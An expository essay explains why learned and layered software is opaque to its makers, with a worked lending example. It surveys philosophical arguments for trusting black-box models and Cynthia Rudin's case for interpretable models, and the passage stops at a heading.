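# Why the makers of learned and layered software cannot readily inspect what it does

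## How software comes to follow rules that nobody wrote

In writing about computers, opacity means that a given person cannot make out the reasons for a system's output. The person may be an applicant whom a bank has turned down, the clerk who reads the refusal off a screen, or the engineer who built the software. A black box is a system that people judge only by its inputs and outputs, because they do not know its inner workings, cannot read them or are not allowed to see them. Both ideas are older than today's artificial intelligence. According to an essay in the magazine Eurozine, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem discussed black boxes in 1964 and noted that experts already used the term often.

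Engineers often do not know what their software will do, even though a computer only carries out the instructions it is given. Some programs follow rules that came out of training. Some depend on layers of software that their developers never look at, and others predict people's behaviour from patterns that nobody has stated.

### A written rule and a trained one

The Eurozine essay describes a small program that its author wrote for Twitter in 2008 to separate spammers from ordinary followers. The program checked whether more than 17 of an account's latest 20 tweets contained links, whether none of those 20 were replies, and whether the owner's self-description used sales words such as "bargain" or "free". It added a point for each yes, subtracted one for each no, and counted any account with three or more points as a spammer. If it shut out a friend by mistake, its author could find the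 line responsible in a minute and change the 17 to an 18. Anyone who wondered about that number could ask the person who had chosen it.

A trained filter can start from the same list of questions, but nobody decides how much each one counts. The programmer collects accounts that people have already sorted into spam and not spam, gives the filter arbitrary settings to start, and has the computer adjust them whenever the filter gets one of those accounts wrong.

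*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the general training procedure. Researchers start with examples, each of which pairs a case with its right answer. They fix the shape of a formula but leave its numbers, the weights, open. They also need a measure of error, called the loss function, which is often the squared difference between the right answer and the formula's answer. A learning algorithm then changes the weights repeatedly, usually by a little at a time, to reduce the average error on the examples. Finally, the researchers try the result on a test set, made up of examples they kept out of the training. They accept the result if it does well, and otherwise alter the set-up and train again.

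Training produces a file of numbers. People wrote the training program, chose the examples and picked the error measure, but nobody wrote the numbers or the learned rule, which is the regularity the system follows as a result of training. Nobody has to find out what the rule is at any point in the procedure, and the test set measures only whether the answers are right.

### Seven borrowers

Suppose a lender has the records of six past borrowers and wants a program that will judge new applicants.

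| Borrowers | Income | Postcode | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | high | north | repaid |
| 4, 5, 6 | low | south | defaulted |
| 7 (new) | high | south | ? |

Among the first six, high income and a northern postcode always go together, so the rules "lend to people with high incomes" and "lend to people in the north" both get all six right.

A little arithmetic shows what training does with this. Write high income as 1 and low as 0, north as 1 and south as 0, repayment as 1 and default as 0. The simplest trainable formula gives each fact a weight and adds up:

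score = w₁ × income + w₂ × postcode

The lender approves anyone who scores above one half. Borrowers 4 to 6 score 0 whatever the weights are, which is correct. Borrowers 1 to 3 score w₁ + w₂, which should be 1. The average squared error over all six is therefore ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which depends only on the sum of the two weights. The error is zero for weights of 1 and 0 (income alone), 0 and 1 (postcode alone), and any other pair that adds up to 1.

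The usual learning algorithm, gradient descent, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, in proportion to the slope, which is how steeply the error changes with that weight. Here the slope is the same for both weights, so they move by the same amount and the gap between them stays constant. If the weights start at 0.8 on income and 0 on postcode, and each step is a quarter of the slope, they go to 0.85 and 0.05, then to 0.875 and 0.075, and settle towards 0.9 and 0.1. If they start at 0 on income and 0.8 on postcode, they settle towards 0.1 and 0.9. In both cases the error on the six borrowers falls towards zero.

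Then the seventh borrower applies, with a high income and a southern postcode. The lender would approve the loan using the first version, which gives a score of 0.9, but refuse it using the second, which gives 0.1. Programmers commonly choose the starting weights at random, so the decision would depend on numbers drawn before training began.

More testing of the ordinary kind would not have helped. If the lender had held back a thousand further records in which income and postcode still went together, both versions would have passed with full marks. It takes a case unlike the training examples to tell them apart. (The general name for such a difference, between the data on which people train or test a system and the data it meets in use, is distribution shift.)

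This small program is still easy to inspect, even though its rule was learned. Anyone who opens the file sees 0.9 beside income and 0.1 beside postcode, and those numbers are the rule. Learned rules become hard to read as the formula grows.

### Networks, layers and profiles

A neural network is a large formula made of many small ones, called neurons. Each neuron is close to the lender's score. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, σ, that works roughly as a threshold. Its output is σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The numbers that the network computes along the way for a particular input are its activations, which change from one applicant to the next while the weights stay the same. Each weight in the lender's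 formula multiplied a named fact, but a weight in the middle of a network multiplies the output of another neuron, which is itself a blend of many earlier values that nobody has named. Large networks have billions of weights, and reading them all would not reveal the rule that the network follows.

A virtual machine is a computer implemented in software that runs on another machine. A Java programmer, for instance, does not normally write for a particular chip. A compiler (a program that translates programs) turns the programmer's code into instructions for a virtual machine. On each device, the virtual machine carries out these instructions, often by translating them again, while the program is running, into instructions for that device's chip. The same program can therefore run on many kinds of device, but its author does not ordinarily see the instructions the chip receives.

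The virtual machine is a runtime layer, which here means any software between a program or model and the hardware that affects what happens when it runs. Compilers count, as do interpreters, which carry out a program's text step by step, and serving systems, which pass many users' requests to a trained model. Such a layer can change results without changing the program's text. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A layer that reorders additions to save time can therefore change a score slightly, which is enough to matter for an applicant exactly on the threshold. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises a distinction by the philosopher Kathleen Creel between knowledge of how an algorithm works as a whole, knowledge of how the code realises it, and knowledge of how a program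 actually ran, on which hardware and with which data. A developer can have plenty of the first two and almost none of the third. This problem affects ordinary software too, since even the simplest program, as the Eurozine essay points out, depends on more code by other people than it contains itself.

A profile is a set of predictions or judgements about a person that a system derives automatically from data about them, whether with a short points table or a large network. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) describes a similar but benign use of data. Hospitals used to discard nearly all the monitoring data from premature babies in intensive care. When researchers analysed all of it, they found patterns that could be used to detect dangerous conditions before any symptom appeared. The same kind of analysis of people's online activity can suggest what they will buy, how they vote or whom they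 desire, whether or not anyone collected the data for that purpose. Müller remarks that even a switched-off phone is a pattern. The system can use a connection between the data and a trait without anyone at the company having thought of it.

Learning, layering and profiling are three ways that software's behaviour becomes hidden from its makers. Training produces a rule that nobody wrote, while layers of software change how a written rule takes effect. Profiling draws conclusions from facts that people disclosed for other reasons. A lender's scoring service may well involve all three, so it is hard to know where to start looking when a decision seems wrong.

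### Opaque to whom, and why

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity, and philosophers such as Doboszewski and Elder still cite her list. The first is secrecy by companies or states, the second is a lack of technical skill in the person who wants to know, and the third comes from the scale and form of machine learning itself.

A spam filter, one of Burrell's own examples, can be opaque in all these ways. The mail provider may keep the filter secret, with good reason, since spammers would otherwise write around it. Even if the provider publishes it, most users cannot read code. A skilled reader can, but if training gave a weight to each of many thousands of words, that reader could see every weight and still not have a satisfying explanation of why one message was marked as junk. The result is a sum of small contributions, many of them from ordinary words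 that happened to be more common in the training set's junk mail. Disclosure removes the secrecy, and education or a hired expert makes up for the lack of skill, but neither does much about scale. Chris Volinsky had full access to the system his team built for the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, yet he told the Eurozine essayist that the final solution combined more than 800 models and that nobody could fully comprehend it.

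Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who does not understand the system. In what he calls shallow opacity, a customer does not know why the bank refused them, but the bank could find out if it wanted to. In standard opacity, the experts do not know either. In deep opacity, even the experts cannot possibly know what the system might do, whatever efforts they make. Claims of deep opacity should be treated with some caution. One can observe that analysts do not understand a system today, but it is much harder to establish that they never could, because that is a prediction about methods not yet invented.

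Doboszewski and Elder report that the philosopher Florian Boge treats opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it has learned as two dimensions of the problem. In the lending example, the path of the two weights from 0.8 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1 is how the program learned, and the rule it ended up with, whether based on income or postcode, is what it learned. With a large network, an engineer could log every change to every weight and still be unable to name the final rule. A tester who feeds the lender's program a few invented applicants could discover that it goes by postcode without knowing why training ended there.

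Stein and Raidl concentrate on how networks learn, which they think philosophers have neglected. They observe that designers have full access to the training process, yet are still surprised by its behaviour. They attribute this to features that training shares with complex natural systems such as the climate. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update depends on the results of earlier updates, and the whole course of training depends on the particular examples. Since these features belong to the way networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. The lender's program is a small example of dependence on starting weights, but two lines of algebra explain it completely, so such dependence does not by itself make a process impossible to understand. Their argument rests on size and nonlinearity, for which no such algebra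 is available. They do expect that a better understanding of how networks learn would also help people see what the networks have learned.

### Turing, Wiener and Weizenbaum

The British mathematician Turing (1950) proposed to test a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a human in written conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at that rate about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might produce a program good enough for the test, if they threw nothing away. He thought it would be faster to write a program like a child's mind and educate it, partly with reward signals that made the events leading up to them more likely to recur and punishment signals that made them less likely to.

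Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to some extent to predict what the machine does. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where people aim for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, though he added that even there they get it only with a struggle. He also addressed a question that still confuses people, which is how a machine's rules can change if rules govern it completely. He answered that the rules that change are of a more modest kind than those that stay fixed, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In modern machine learning, the constitution corresponds to the learning algorithm, which people wrote and can read, and the laws passed under it correspond to the weights.

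*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) described existing checkers programs that weighed a fixed list of factors, such as pieces lost and freedom to move, and adjusted the weights according to games won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them. The programmer had supplied every factor but was still surprised by the strategy. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), accepted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they could build. But he worried that they would understand it only after it had done damage, when even a good explanation would be of little use. In his example, a program that maximises a factory's output of bottles may bankrupt the owner with unsaleable stock before the owner learns that production should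 have stopped six months earlier.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that programs written entirely by people can also become incomprehensible, which may be more unsettling because it requires no learning. The trade magazine Computers and People (1976) quoted his view that the truism that a computer can do only what people tell it to do is problematical, because there are many ways to "tell" a computer something. The Eurozine essay describes the argument of his chapter on incomprehensible programs. Teams build large systems over many years, and most of the original programmers have left by the time the systems come into use. After that, no person or small group understands the whole. Weizenbaum concluded that nobody can know the criteria on which such a system's decisions rest, and that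 nobody dares to change it much, because a substantial change may break it beyond repair. In 1987 he gave Globus, a simulation of the world economy, as an example of a program that he thought no one could ever properly comprehend. It had about ten thousand lines, a fifth of the length of an average iPhone app in 2013. His student Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, argued that the less people can comprehend a system, the more they have to rely on trust.

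The Eurozine essayist uses this history to fairly criticize journalists who write as if software had been easy to understand until machine learning came along. But hand-written and trained software are hard to understand for different reasons, and the difference affects any remedy. Someone had a reason for each line of an old hand-written system, and documentation, patience and money could recover a good part of what has been forgotten. Nobody chose the weights in a trained network for reasons of that sort, so anyone who wants an account of the rule has to construct one. The distinction is not absolute. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1967 that programmers can rarely foresee how the parts of a large program will interact, so hand-written software can also behave in ways for which no single line or author is responsible.

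### Four responses

People who agree on this still disagree about what to do. Some would accept learned systems as black boxes and trust them on their record, arguing that a method can prove reliable without anyone explaining it. Doboszewski and Elder make this argument for images of black holes where independent methods check the results. Others would use only interpretable models, at least for serious decisions, meaning models simple enough for a person to follow how they reach each output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability would keep the large networks and try to work out from their weights and activations what computation they perform. Some critics hold that most of the opacity that hurts people comes from secrecy and from choices that companies and governments made, so they would demand disclosure.

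## The case for treating a learned system as a black box

People who would accept learned systems as black boxes do not deny that explanations are useful. They deny that anyone needs one before relying on a system. Their argument is short:

1. A good reason to rely on an output is a reason to think it correct.
2. A well-checked record of correct outputs on similar cases is such a reason, whether or not anyone can say how the system produced them.
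3. So a person can have good reason to rely on a system that nobody can explain.

Few people would reject this basic argument. Most disputes are about how well a system's track record predicts its performance in new cases, and whether people want more from a decision than that it is probably correct.

### Medicines without a mechanism

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used the history of medicine to argue for this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they have prescribed lithium to steady moods for half a century while its mechanism remains uncertain. London thinks medicine is rarely like structural engineering, because so much about the causes of disease is unknown. Critics of black boxes tend to picture an expert as an engineer who can calculate why a bridge will bear its load.

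He adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, and only a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. He argues that where knowledge of causes is patchy, as it is in medicine, tests of results are better evidence than theories of mechanism, and that a less accurate tool leads to missed diagnoses and needless further tests. He concludes that a blanket preference for explainable tools over more accurate ones is unjustified in medicine. This conclusion matters only if readable tools are less accurate, which advocates of readable models dispute.

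The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a learned system may depend on things that vary between hospitals, such as the make of the scanner or how staff keep records. A tablet is the same chemical in every hospital, and a drug trial samples people from roughly the population that doctors will treat. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends black boxes in medicine but notes that Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote) argues that opacity in medical models is a problem partly because it can hinder efforts to make them work on new cases.

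Doboszewski and Elder describe a failure of this kind in cosmology. A model trained on simulated galaxies could estimate the overall density of matter from a single galaxy to within about 10%. But a model trained on either of two families of simulations could not do the same for galaxies from the other. Because the network was opaque, nobody could easily establish what it had learned. Nguyen (2026) makes a similar point about the whole field in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. The regularities that researchers have found in deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity that people measure on Earth also keeps the Moon in its orbit.

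London anticipated some of this. With drugs, too, patients in the clinic often differ from patients in trials, and doctors have to guess how age or another illness will change a drug's effect. He would have regulators approve each system for named tasks, much as they approve a drug for named conditions, after tests on several sets of data and trials against ordinary care. Hospitals would then keep rechecking its accuracy. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that black boxes take more work to use safely than they seem to. A system has to be tested again wherever conditions differ in a way that matters, and it is hard to know in advance which differences matter without an account of the rule the system learned.

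### What an unexplained answer is good for

Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist, reported in 2019 that most of the colleagues she asked said they avoided deep learning mainly because they did not know how to interpret the results. She replied that an unexplained answer can still be worth having, and described three situations in which it is.

One reason to use a black box is that a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one. In her own field, people outline objects by hand in images of a material's internal structure. A trained system does this well, though not perfectly, and a few disputed pixels matter little beside the hours it saves a graduate student. Another reason is that the black box gives the best results available, even if mistakes are serious, as when a system helps radiologists find cancers. Finally, a black box can prompt research. A deep learning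 system could tell men's retinas from women's, though nobody had noticed a difference, and researchers then set out to find it.

Holm acknowledged limits to this argument. She wrote that it presumes a user who can work out the consequences of errors, and that a black box cannot supply causes or understanding. Another difficulty is that an error may harm someone other than the system's user. Her standard example of a minor mistake is an unwanted advertisement, which does the vendor little harm. When a lender's program wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant may lose a house, while the lender loses some interest.

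The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) doubts that interpretability is the right thing to ask for. Beisbart and Räz (2022) set out her argument in *Philosophy of science at sea*. People want interpretability for other ends, such as justifying their use of a model, finding discrimination, or combining the model's output with human judgement. They can describe each of these ends without mentioning interpretability, so she concludes that they should pursue the ends directly. For example, running invented applicants through the lender's program is enough to show whether it goes by postcode.

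Beisbart and Räz think that this is too quick. Interpretability might be valuable in itself, or it might be like money, which serves many purposes that people can describe without mentioning it. Krishnan's conclusion also may not follow from her premises, since people may need interpretability to reach a goal that they can describe without it. The postcode test works because somebody already suspects that the postcode matters. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of a network that sorts medical images into cancer and not cancer by using non-medical information included in them by mistake. Scientists find such shortcuts hard to anticipate, and a tester who has not noticed the stray information has no reason to vary it.

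### Steps that nobody could follow

Whether anyone could explain these systems with enough effort is a separate question. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, held that nobody could explain some computations. He called a process essentially epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if that person's nature makes it impossible to know every element of the process that bears on whether to believe its result. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, but Beisbart and Räz apply the idea to neural networks, because no human could follow in a reasonable time either the computations of training or those that lead from one input to one output.

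Defenders of black boxes can build an argument on this:

1. No human could check every relevant step of a large computation.
2. People nevertheless have good reason to believe the results of some large computations, such as weather forecasts.
3. So their reason cannot be that somebody checked every step.

The argument is sound but proves less than it may seem to. Durán and Jongsma illustrate opacity by imagining that someone halts a running algorithm. No human, they write, could account for its state at that moment or predict its later states. That is roughly true of a large network but not of many ordinary programs. For example, a program that sorts a million names by inserting them one at a time into a growing list makes far more comparisons than anyone could follow. Yet at any pause between insertions, its author can say that the names inserted so far are in alphabetical order, which is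 enough to show why the final list will be right. People can understand a computation without following its steps if they have a short, true description of what the steps achieve. Humphreys's definition does not settle whether researchers can find such descriptions for trained networks, which is a question for experiment.

### Computational reliabilism

If nobody can check the steps, something else has to justify belief in the result. Computational reliabilism is the most developed account of what that is. *Grounds for trust* (2019) introduced it for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI. It holds that researchers have good reason to believe a system's results when a reliable process produces them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal version compares two probabilities:

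P(next results trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy, given an unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

The inequality sets no minimum. A process that is right 60% of the time satisfies it when the alternative is right half the time, and nobody would let such a process choose a dose of chemotherapy, which is the task in Durán and Jongsma's own example. Most of the work therefore falls to the evidence that a process is reliable enough. They take over four indicators of reliability from the earlier account:

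- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers find out whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** This covers the methods and practices by which people have designed, coded and run such algorithms.
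- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge, evaluate and sanction the system.

Durán and Jongsma put most weight on expert knowledge, because medicine depends so heavily on it. They also add transparency, which they call necessary but not sufficient. This fits awkwardly with a theory whose main attraction was that it could do without transparency, and they leave the relation between the two for later work. *Beyond transparency* (2025) returns to the position that all the indicators lie outside the algorithm. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Durán's later categories include the social processes by which communities come to accept a system. Acceptance looks like weak evidence unless the people who accept the system have checked it. The most recent version, in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), makes the more modest claim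 that reliability gives people defeasible reasons, which new evidence can overturn. It also counts complementarity (a person and a system doing better together than either does alone) as an indicator.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot achieve what its supporters want. Suppose a second program produces a diagram of how the first one works. A doctor needs some reason to believe the diagram is accurate, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. This is a serious objection to post-hoc explanations, but it does not apply to a model that needs no second program, such as the lender's formula with its two weights.

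A harder problem for reliabilism is that a good average record may be a poor guide to the case at hand. Suppose a diagnostic system has correctly diagnosed 950 of 1,000 patients. It was right for 882 of the 900 patients with a common form of the disease, or 98%, but for only 68 of the 100 with a rare form. A doctor who knows that the next patient has the rare form should go by 68%, not 95%. But the doctor can do this only if somebody has thought to divide the record by form of the disease, and there are endless ways to divide it. Knowing what the system responds to would help in choosing among them.

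Durán and Jongsma also accept that a reliable prediction can justify a doctor's belief without justifying any particular treatment. If a system detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors will give antibiotics at once and others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups can say they are putting safety first. So Durán and Jongsma want doctors to deliberate over the output and discuss the options with patients. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) take up this gap between belief and action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and still see reasons for fear. Deliberation is harder when the doctor doesn't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

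### Human judgement is opaque too

A rule against opaque decision-makers would exclude most human experts. London describes clinical judgement as the product of associations in a neural network in the clinician's head, which other people often cannot inspect. Durán and Jongsma report that Zerilli and colleagues (2019) reject the common assumptions that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers have to be and that people can effectively inspect human decisions. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of a hiring committee, whose report may describe a candidate's references as unconvincing but never describes the neurons of the committee's members. The argument is that people who accept such coarse reasons from a committee cannot consistently demand the full inner workings of a machine.

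Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a stricter standard for machines. The argument from consistency assumes that human and machine decisions are alike, and there are grounds to doubt this. A committee's coarse reason is informative because the reader knows roughly how people judge references. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* notes that many philosophers do not think current algorithms have reasons at that level at all. Machines also make mistakes that no human would. Ratti points out that changing a few pixels too slightly for people to notice can make a network's performance drop. Every hospital that uses the same program also shares all of its faults, whereas doctors' bad habits differ somewhat even within one hospital.

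Machines also have the advantage that a tester can run a program on thousands of slightly altered cases, which nobody can do with a judge or a surgeon. It seems fair to require more testing of machines than of people, and to be slower to trust reliability that can't be tested this way. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that opaque decisions threaten the autonomy of the people they affect, whether a machine or a person makes them. On that argument, which avoids the dispute, an applicant can demand reasons for a bank's decision whether its program or its manager made it.

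### Black holes as a test case

Doboszewski and Elder base their case for black boxes on the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world. It collects sparse and noisy data that fit many very different images. Algorithms must fill the gaps with assumptions, for example that the image is fairly smooth. The analysis is slow. The collaboration published its first image, of the black hole in the galaxy M87, in 2019 from data collected in 2017, and its image from the 2018 data did not appear until 2024. Planned extensions of the array would observe for months each year instead of about a week, so a faster method would be very useful.

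Doboszewski and Elder begin with an easier case. About 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in archived pictures from the Hubble space telescope. Researchers trained a network on these classifications and ran it on the whole archive. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Almost a third remained unconfirmed, but this did little harm because the scientists used the network to find where to look and relied on their own inspection to confirm the trails.

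In research on black holes, Doboszewski and Elder set conditions on the work around the opaque component. The training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers must track the biases their choices introduce. They must also test the system on cases where other methods have already given answers. If they use it beyond those cases, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

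These checks would justify trust in the system reasonably well if the telescope kept observing black holes it has already imaged, at about the same resolution. Astronomers could run older, slower methods for the same task whenever the learned system produced a surprising result. But even in this example, which is meant to support the view, much of the track record that the view relies on does not exist yet. Doboszewski and Elder find little agreement on what the training data should contain, and say it is too early to judge how well researchers are tracking bias. At the time of writing, the collaboration had not used machine learning in its official images.

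The checks fail for finer detail. A method called PRIMO has used the same 2017 data to produce a picture of the M87 black hole that is twice as sharp. It learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes how coarse features correlate with fine ones, and it uses these correlations to add detail too fine for the telescopes to resolve. No independent method can confirm that detail. Agreement with the 2019 image would not be fully independent evidence either, because the simulations assumed a black hole mass that came partly from the 2019 analysis. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that nobody should treat the extra detail as reliable.

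PRIMO is not a deep network, and its algorithm is not especially opaque. The trouble comes from the simulations, which people wrote. For the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, the collaboration compared its simulations with eleven observational constraints, and none met them all. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one constraint after longer runs. The scientists could not tell whether the physics, the measurements or the numerical methods were to blame. Even if a system is easy to read, it may inherit the faults of these simulations when it learns from them.

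Doboszewski and Elder think that success in such a difficult science should make people optimistic about black boxes elsewhere, but this is the least convincing part of their argument. Astronomers can compare their results with those of other methods, and, as Doboszewski and Elder say themselves, a biased picture of a black hole is unlikely to do anyone serious harm. A lender has no slower, more trusted method to check its predictions against, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The checks that support the use of a black box in astronomy may therefore be missing for the decisions that people most want explained.

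### What scientists give up

Humphreys was less comfortable with opacity than some of the philosophers who build on his definition. He thought that computational methods push humans away from the centre of science, because a network builds its own internal representations, which may correspond to features of the world that people have no concepts for. In that case scientists lose control over what their models represent, even if the predictions are good.

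Ratti replies that scientists lose only some of their control. In his view, they have control to the degree that they can establish whether a tool meets their field's standards and can trace how it works. They still choose the data, the measure of success and much else about a learned system. How much the remaining opacity matters depends on their goal. In cancer genomics, biologists cannot turn a large model into an account of which molecules act on which, so they cannot judge it by their usual standards of explanation. But if they only want to sort tumours into molecular types, they can compare its classifications with clinical and laboratory measurements.

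But Ratti also argues that such tools change what scientists aim to do. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain mechanisms, and a tool that is good only at prediction and classification draws them towards those tasks instead. People cannot detect this drawback from the tool's record of correct answers, because the record covers only the questions they put to the tool.

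## The case for using only models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that when a decision matters to someone's life, people should use an interpretable model rather than an opaque one explained afterwards. She thinks interpretable models are usually just as accurate, and that explanations added later are often wrong.

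Rudin makes exceptions to this demand. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she, Chen and colleagues see little need for a readable model in advertising, or where a person can check and correct the output, as when a program outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. They also refuse to give one definition of interpretability for every field. They call a model interpretable if its makers have restricted its form in ways that help people in the relevant field understand it, and the restrictions that suit a loan application make no sense for a photograph.

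### Rules, points and curves

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top until one applies. A program called CORELS produced the following list from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years of release:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
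3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like something a person might have jotted down, but it came out of training. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it cuts errors by at least one percentage point.

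A points score is even easier to use. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep:

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 further |
| Female | −6 |

Patients who score more than 1 may need to come in for a test. A woman of 65 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she screens positive. With normal blood pressure she would score 0 and screen negative. The table also shows how whole groups are affected. Every man of 60 or over screens positive whatever his weight, because his age alone gives him 4 points. A doctor who finds that wasteful can dispute the number of points given for age.

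An additive model replaces the fixed points with curves:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + …

Training shapes each curve, and a reader can plot the curves one at a time. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of reoffending. The risk should fall with age and then level off, and a straight line cannot represent that pattern. A limitation of this form is that age has the same effect at every blood pressure, unless the makers add a term for the two together.

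Short models also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 5% of forms with five entries.

### Why a simple model is likely to exist

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same murder. Breiman also believed that accurate models generally have to be complicated. Rudin disagrees, arguing that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough for people to read.

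The Rashomon set is the collection of all models whose error is within some small amount, ε, of the best. If F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, and f* is the model with the smallest error, then

Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

The lender's income rule and postcode rule both fitted the six past borrowers perfectly, so they belong to such a set even when ε is zero.

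Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, show the effect in credit records from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. They trained seven kinds of model, including a neural network and an additive model, and all seven predicted defaults about equally well. But the models relied on different facts. When the researchers scrambled the figures for how much of their available credit people were using, one model's error rose by 23%, while the error of the additive model, which depended most on recent credit inquiries, hardly changed.

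The argument from many good models to a simple one comes from Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Think of models as points in a space, where two models are close together if they make similar predictions.
2. Suppose that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ of it.
3. If the Rashomon set is large, several separate balls of radius δ fit inside it.
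4. Each ball contains a simple model, by step 2, and that model is accurate, because the whole ball lies inside the set.

So there are at least as many simple, accurate models as there are balls that fit. This argument depends heavily on step 2, which is an assumption about the problem. Suppose that borrowers repaid exactly when an odd number of ten facts about them were true, and that every combination of facts was equally common. Any rule that left out one of the ten would predict repayment no better than a coin toss. Rudin and colleagues accept that when outcomes follow a complicated rule with no element of chance, the Rashomon set can be tiny.

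They expect large sets where outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with the same recorded facts can have different outcomes. For example, suppose a complicated model is wrong about 10% of borrowers and a simple one about 14%, and then illness and job losses reverse the outcome for a random fifth of borrowers. The complicated model is now wrong about 26% of them (four fifths of its old mistakes, plus a fifth of its old successes), and the simple model about 28.4%. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2.4, so if ε is 3 points, the noise has brought the simple model into the set.

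*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a second mechanism, in which analysts respond to noise by choosing simpler models. Noise makes a model's error vary more from one sample to the next, so a model that does well in training is more likely to do worse on new cases. Analysts who notice this restrict themselves to simpler models. A larger share of those models are nearly as good as the best, a pattern the researchers found in 19 datasets. This pattern matters less to Rudin's case than the analysts' move to simpler models, which they make only when those models do at least as well on new data.

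Rudin came to this view through practical work. From 2007 she helped predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than a simple statistical model. But the power engineers could read the simple model, and their comments exposed faults in the data, which led to better predictions.

Even when a good simple model probably exists, finding it can be very slow. CART, a widely taught method from 1984, builds a decision tree (a branching series of questions) one question at a time and never goes back to fix a bad choice. On one standard test problem, it produced a tree with 16 endpoints that classified about 69% of new cases correctly. A newer program that searches for the best whole tree found one with 9 endpoints that classified about 73% correctly. Other programs now list every good tree so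 an expert can pick one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover almost all of such a list using a small fraction of the time and memory that earlier methods needed. According to *Falling Trees* (2026), recent work has also found models in these sets that do well on fairness, robustness and privacy.

### The asthma rule

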